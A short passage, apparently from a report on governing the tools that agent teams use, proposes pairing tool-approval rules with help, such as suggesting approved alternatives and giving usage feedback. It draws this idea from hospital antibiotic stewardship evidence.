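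Combining rules with help has the best evidence of the three in hospitals, but that evidence is about antibiotics, so applying it to tools is an inference. For example, reviewers who refuse a tool could name an approved one that does the same job, explain which access caused the problem, and offer to help with a smaller request. Teams could also get regular feedback on how their agents use the tools they already have. This might reduce the delays and distrust that worried some hospitals, and so make teams less tempted to connect unapproved tools.
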